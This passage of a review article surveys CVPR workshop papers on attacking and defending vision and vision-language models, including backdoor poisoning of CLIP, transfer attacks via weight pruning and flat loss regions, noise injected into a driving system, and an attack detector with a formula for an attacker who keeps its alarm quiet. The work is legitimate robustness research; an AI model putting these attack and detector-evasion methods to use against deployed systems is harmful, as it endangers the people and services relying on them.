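|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 80.9 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| Blended | 98.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| SIG | 90.9 | 48.5 | 0.3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 62.7 |
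| SSBA | 66.2 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 62.1 |

UBT lowered accuracy by at most two points, compared with three to four for CleanCLIP. The choice of tokens, the idea in the paper's title, made a noticeable difference only against SSBA. Without it, the attacks succeeded between 0.01% and 4.3% of the time. Most of the benefit came from finding the poisoned pairs and unlearning them.

The defender in this study runs the training platform and can search the data for poisoned pairs, which someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do. The study also covers only one small model and only attackers who did not know about the defence. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes the same method at greater length and also starts from poisoned samples. The weakness comes from training on more web data than anyone can check, so newer models that learn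 this way are presumably exposed as well.

### Relations between objects

Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues studied a failure that occurs without an attack in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Does Not Improve Relational Understanding*. They showed 59 vision-language models a picture and asked them to choose the correct caption, for example between "a brown horse and an orange cat" and the same caption with the colours swapped. The models had up to 4.3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 12.8 billion samples.

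Larger models and datasets improved accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted and corrupted images, but not on tests of relations, where most models barely did better than chance. The largest model scored 50.5% on these tests, while NegCLIP, about a fiftieth of its size, scored 70.4%.

The likely reason is that CLIP-like models learn by picking out an image's caption from a batch in which most of the others describe entirely different things. Recognizing a horse and a cat is enough, so the model gains little from learning which of them is brown, and more data of the same kind does not change that. *What's left can't be right* (2023) had already argued that scale alone could not fix CLIP's poor grasp of left and right, because distances between CLIP's features do not match differences in meaning. NegCLIP's training adds "hard negatives", wrong captions that closely resemble the right one, so the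 model has to learn the difference. BLIP, whose training also includes generating captions, did better than most models on questions about attributes such as colour.

NegCLIP's lead may be partly due to its data rather than its objective, though. Its developers also fine-tuned it on 330,000 labelled relations, as Al-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge. The same developers created several of the tests, and a model trained on reworded captions has an advantage in a test made of them. *UniBench* (Al-Tahan et al., 2024), a larger study with the same lead author, again found better data and tailored objectives more promising than scale. It also found that the best models struggled to count and to read single digits.

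Newer models, which generate text instead of only matching it to pictures, still struggled with relations at first. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2024) tested such models on simple diagrams, where they recognized relations only about 60% to 65% of the time. But by October 2026, scale clearly helped. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) made models choose between a scene with the same objects as the examples and one with the same relation between objects. The share of relational choices rose from 26% for the smallest Gemma-4 model to 100% for the largest, and in the Qwen3.5 family from 50% to 89% before a slight dip. Step-by-step reasoning raised this share further in every family.

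The 2024 title is therefore out of date as a general statement about vision-language models. It may still be right about CLIP-like training, which doesn't require a model to write captions word by word and so put "brown horse" in the right order. The newer test is also different, and a preference for familiar objects is not quite the same as an inability to see relations. On matched captions, *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports persistent failures in a comparison that includes CLIP, BLIP and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a recent but fairly small model.

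### A language model in a wargame

*Large Language Models in Wargaming* (Chen and Chu, 2024) was the furthest from computer vision. Chen and Chu used GPT-4 as an adviser in a commercial wargame, in a simple scenario where one aircraft attacks a defended command building. After each development they gave GPT-4 a description and a screenshot and asked for the next move, and the mission succeeded.

The robustness tests used misspelled words, strings of nonsense and changed units, so that distances in nautical miles became millimetres. GPT-4 still interpreted the messages correctly and gave much the same advice. The abstract nevertheless refers to language models' "susceptibility" to hostile inputs, while the results section reports "complete resilience". The results section is closer to what happened, but two garbled messages in one scenario are not enough to establish complete resilience.

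These inputs are closer to a shift in the data, such as the messy entries a tired operator might type, though the paper calls them adversarial. A missile range in millimetres is obviously wrong, whereas a real opponent would supply a plausible false range or hide an instruction in a document that the model reads. Chen and Chu did not test either kind of attack. They accept that other language models might do worse than GPT-4. Their next paper for the workshop, in 2026, was about vulnerabilities in vision-language models.

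## What did the other papers add on attacks and defences?

Of the workshop's eight remaining papers, four present attacks and four present defences or tests. Only two involve a foundation model. One attacks OFA-Large, which handles both images and text, and the other uses CLIP to protect a different model. The other six deal with conventional classifiers, a driving system, visual tracking, image generation and 3D scenes. Three of the attack papers are still close to the workshop's theme because they try to make attacks developed on a surrogate model work on a hidden one, which was also the task in the driving challenge.

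### Why attacks fail on other models

Suppose the surrogate is the simple stop-sign program, whose score the attack lowered by 1, from +0.6 to −0.4. A hidden program also gives the original picture +0.6 and has weights of the same size, but their signs match the surrogate's for only 60% of the pixels. Changes to those pixels lower its score by 0.6 and changes to the others raise it by 0.4, so the score falls by 0.2 and the program still reports a stop sign. The attack would transfer only if the signs matched for more than 80% of the pixels.

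The same problem is worse in deep networks. An attacker may take hundreds of small steps, and the image overfits to the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that other models lack. In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how narrow this dependence can be. They made adversarial examples with seven existing methods, then removed the 0.5% of the surrogate's parameters that mattered most to each example's success. The attacks' success rate on the surrogate fell from about 98% to between 16% and 51%, depending on the method. Removing the least important 0.5% made almost no difference.

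Overfitting harms targeted attacks most, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, can transfer more than 90% of the time.

### Many versions of one surrogate

An image that misleads several models at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, but an attacker may not have several suitable models. In *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2024) make variants of the models the attacker does have. At each step of the attack, they switch off a random half of the 70% of a network's weights that are closest to zero. The attacker doesn't need to train or store the variants, and each still works reasonably well because networks usually have many weights they can do without.

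The researchers compared this with a strong combination of older techniques, and with the same combination plus Ghost Networks, which makes variants by disturbing a network without regard to which parts are important. They used three or four convolutional networks (the older type of image model) as surrogates and allowed changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The targeted success rates, in percent, were:

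| Hidden target | Older techniques | With Ghost Networks | With weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other convolutional networks | 75.2 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 34.7 | 40.7 | 52.2 |
| Transformers and other newer designs | 27.8 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 27 | 43 | 50 |

The result for Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, is the most striking because the attacker knew nothing about its design. But the researchers tested only 100 images, and they counted an attack as successful if any label the service returned was close in meaning to the target. None of the named models was a foundation model, possibly because the work dates from a preprint of August 2022.

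Su and colleagues later retested weight pruning using a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. It succeeded an average of 12.1% of the time against five transformers and CLIP, and 1.8% of the time against CLIP alone. Their own method, RaPA, also removes parameters at random but doesn't protect the large ones. It averaged 45.0% overall and 15.6% against CLIP alone.

They justify random removal with an approximation. If the attacker removes each parameter with a small probability p, then

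average loss ≈ loss on the full model + ½p(1 − p) × total importance

The attacker minimises this loss, which is low when the model gives the chosen wrong answer. The importance of a parameter θ is θ² times the second derivative of the loss with respect to θ, and an image that relies heavily on a few parameters is penalised. Because importance grows with θ², the most important parameters are probably often large, and the 2024 method leaves large parameters in every variant. That would explain why the general idea did much better in the retest than the workshop's version.

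### Flat regions of the loss

*Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Real-World Adversarial Attacks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, by Ye, Xu and colleagues, studied an arrangement some companies use, in which a small model runs on users' devices and a larger one runs on the company's servers. An attacker can inspect the small model and use it as a surrogate for the larger one.

They look for an altered image on which the surrogate's loss is high and also changes little nearby. If the hidden model's loss is roughly a shifted version of the surrogate's, an image on a broad plateau should still do well after the shift, while one on a narrow peak may not. They write the aim as

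maximise L(g(x′), y) − λ‖∇L(g(x′), y)‖

Here g is the surrogate, x′ is the altered image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and λ sets the weight given to flatness. An exact calculation would take too much computation, so the method averages gradients from a few random points around the image.

The published formula for this last step does not seem to match its aim of finding a plateau in the loss. It gives extra weight to the gradient at the image and subtracts the average gradient around it, which favours peaks, where the image's loss is higher than that of its surroundings. The experiments may have used a different formula, or the benefit may come from the random noise itself, which Ye and colleagues suggest helps by adding variety.

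The method worked better than rival attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and changes of up to 8 brightness levels, it misled the smaller ResNet-18 on 51.5% of images, compared with 37.2% for the next best attack. For OFA-Large, the foundation model, the figures were 14.0% and 9.5%. OFA-Large was the hardest target for this attack with every surrogate. But the surrogates were ordinary public models, and a company's device model might resemble its server model much more closely, especially if the company trained one to imitate the other.

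Ye and colleagues also let the attacker send a few queries to the hidden model, and report a gain of up to 21.99%. This figure looks like a mistake, because the comparison for that pair of models starts from a success rate of 15.14%, which the paper elsewhere gives for a rival method. Their own method scored 18.48% without queries and 18.47% with them. Without this figure, the largest gain is about one percentage point.

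### Less visible changes

Larger changes to an image often help an attack transfer, but people may notice them. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a mask to change only the half of the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. Fudan's winning challenge entry also used a mask, but built it around objects. Zhang and colleagues also use two established techniques to improve transfer. They resize and pad the image at random, so that the attack can't depend on exact positions, and they carry over part of the direction from earlier steps.

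They multiply the success rate by SSIM, which measures similarity to the original. This is stricter than the challenge's formula, which gave any successful attack at least half credit. When transferred from a ResNet-50 surrogate to a hidden Inception v3, another convolutional network, their attack scored 57.8 out of 100, compared with 34.5 for the best of three older methods.

The mask improves fidelity but somewhat reduces transfer, despite what the paper's title suggests. The success rate rose as the researchers let the attack change more of the picture, whereas the combined score peaked when it could change about half. The other two techniques presumably make up for the lost transfer.

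The attack was also weak against most defended models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it scored between 5 and 11 on three of the four adversarially trained targets, slightly worse than a basic one-step attack. When the surrogate was adversarially trained too, it scored between 51 and 69 on the other three. In a separate demonstration, an altered picture of a banana fooled image recognition on two Chinese shopping platforms, Taobao and PinDuoDuo. This single example shows only that such a failure is possible. The attack changed just 2% of the pixels, but by up to 100 brightness levels.

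### Transfer to newer models

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a good surrogate can matter more than using a clever method. Against one defended network, all four attacks scored between 4 and 7 when computed on the ordinary ResNet-50, but even the weakest scored 30 when computed on a defended surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on CLIP fit this pattern, since changes computed on one version of CLIP transferred well to others.

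It would also explain why CLIP is so hard to attack starting from a conventional classifier. Su and colleagues raised the success rate against it to only 25.9%, even after combining RaPA with a specially retrained surrogate. These were targeted attacks, however, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer has an easier task.

CLIP dates from 2021 and doesn't generate text, so it is only a rough guide to current models that answer questions in words. The workshop's 2026 challenge provides more direct evidence. Teams that relied mainly on gradient attacks scored about twice as high as unaltered images, so these attacks can still work on vision-language models. But the scores combine results from the known model and the hidden one, so they don't measure how much of the success came from transfer. They also don't measure the effects of weight pruning or flat regions separately.

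### Noise inside a driving system

*Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked UniAD, a driving model made up of connected modules. One module tracks other road users and another maps the road. A third uses both results to predict where the road users will go, and a planner then chooses the car's path. If the tracker misses a cyclist, the predictor can't forecast the cyclist's path, and the planner may treat the space as free.

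The attack adds noise to the camera images and also to the information that passes between modules. The researchers adjust all the noise together over ten steps, to increase the errors of every module at once. They tested it on nuScenes, the dataset of recorded drives, against two attacks that alter only the images:

| Measure | No attack | One noise pattern for all images | Noise fitted to each image | Noise in images and between modules |
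|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users tracked | 44.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Error in predicted paths | 0.73 m | 1.12 m | 1.42 m | 2.99 m |
| Error in planned path | 1.09 m | 1.31 m | 2.90 m | 5.37 m |
| Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the severe planning errors to mistakes that build up from one module to the next, but judging by their figures, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Under the single noise pattern, the system lost most of the road users it had been tracking, yet the planning error rose by only 22 centimetres, perhaps because many recorded drives require little more than continuing along the road. The last two attacks damaged tracking equally, but the planning error was almost twice as large when noise was also added between modules, so much of the extra error must come from noise added after the tracker.

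Few real attackers could add that noise, because they would need to alter the model's internal data while the car was driving. Anyone with that much access could probably change the planned path directly. The attack is more useful to developers, who can use it to find weak connections and train the modules to tolerate errors. The comparison with other attacks also favours this one, because it adds noise in five places and the others do so in only one.

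Another limit of the recorded drives is that the car's mistakes cannot affect what its cameras see next. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, instead tested driving agents in the CARLA simulator, where each decision changes the scene that follows. Its attacks, which did not require access to the model's internals, simulated blur from sound waves and distortion from electromagnetic interference, and added ghost objects to the camera images.

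### Detection and the informed attacker

A defence can stop every existing attack and still be weak, because the people who designed those attacks did not know about it. Once a defence is in use, attackers can study it and include it in their calculations. If it raises an alarm when some score α is too high, for example, the attacker can

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λα(x + δ)

and so look for a change that misleads the model while keeping the alarm quiet. A test against this informed attacker shows whether the defence has removed a weakness or merely moved it. Without one, a high detection rate describes only the attacks in the experiment and may collapse when somebody tries a new one.

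Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, present a promising defence that has not faced this test. Action recognition models label what people are doing in a video. The detector gives CLIP 32 frames from the same video, along with the list of possible actions, and CLIP scores how well each action fits. The detector then compares CLIP's probabilities, p_c, with those of the action model, p_a:

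α = ½[D(p_a‖p_c) + D(p_c‖p_a)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. α is large when the action model confidently classifies a video as swimming but CLIP classifies it as cooking. The defender sets the alarm threshold using only clean videos, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

The researchers tested their detector on four attacks against each of four action models. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked video higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their detector averaged 0.911 and never fell below 0.837, while the better of two earlier methods averaged 0.645. It also processed at least 78 frames per second on every graphics card they tried, which is fast enough for live video.

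Some attacks make the action model give a wrong answer with low confidence, which makes its disagreement with CLIP look small. The successful version of the detector therefore treats the model's first choice as certain. Without that step, the average AUC was only 0.736.

The clean test videos included only those that the action model had labelled correctly. In practice, the model would mislabel some clean videos, and these errors would also tend to produce disagreement with CLIP, so false alarms would probably be more common than in the test. An operator might find some of those alarms useful, but they would not indicate an attack.

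The attackers had full access to the action model but did not try to mislead CLIP. Mumcu and Yilmaz accept that an attack on both could succeed. CLIP is public, and other papers at the workshop showed that small pixel changes and written words can mislead it. The detector probably still makes an attack harder, because one altered video would have to push two different models towards the same wrong action, but the experiments do not measure how much harder.

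### Tracking, image generation and 3D scenes

Three more papers in CVPR's proceedings cover other kinds of vision system. *ResampleTrack*, by Ren, Chen and colleagues, which CVPR accepted as an extended abstract, concerns visual tracking, in which a program follows one object through a video. Many trackers use their last estimate to decide where to look next, so a small error can grow until they lose the object. The proposed defence resamples the video as it arrives, recalculating each pixel from the ones around it. This can break up noise that depends on exact pixel values. But an attacker who knows about the defence can simulate the resampling and keep only changes that survive it, much as Zhang and colleagues' attack resizes images at random. Only results against such an attacker could show that resampling offers lasting protection.

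Hong's *Learning to Schedule Resistant to Adversarial Attacks in Diffusion Probabilistic Models* deals with models that create images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. A schedule sets how much noise remains at each step, and Hong's proposal is to learn a schedule that resists attacks. The paper focuses on Lipschitz singularities. A function f is Lipschitz if some fixed number K satisfies

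‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖

for all inputs a and b, so that a small change in the input has a limited effect. At a singularity no such K exists, and a tiny change may have a very large effect. A schedule that avoids these points would close off one opportunity for attackers, but K can be finite and still large enough for an attack to work. The schedule is part of the model, so a fair white-box test has to compute the attack through the new schedule, not reuse one designed for the old.

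*Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, studies networks that learn a 3D scene from photographs and can then show it from new angles. The network learns the colour and density at each point in space by trying to reproduce the photographs. Corruption is a different problem here than in classification because damaged pictures become part of what the network learns. The network may be able to average out a flaw in one photograph if it conflicts with the other views, but if every picture has the same blur, there may be no sharp view to correct it. A corruption benchmark can measure how such systems cope with poor cameras and bad conditions, but it doesn't include an attacker, who could do more damage than ordinary corruption of the same size by choosing which photographs to alter and how.
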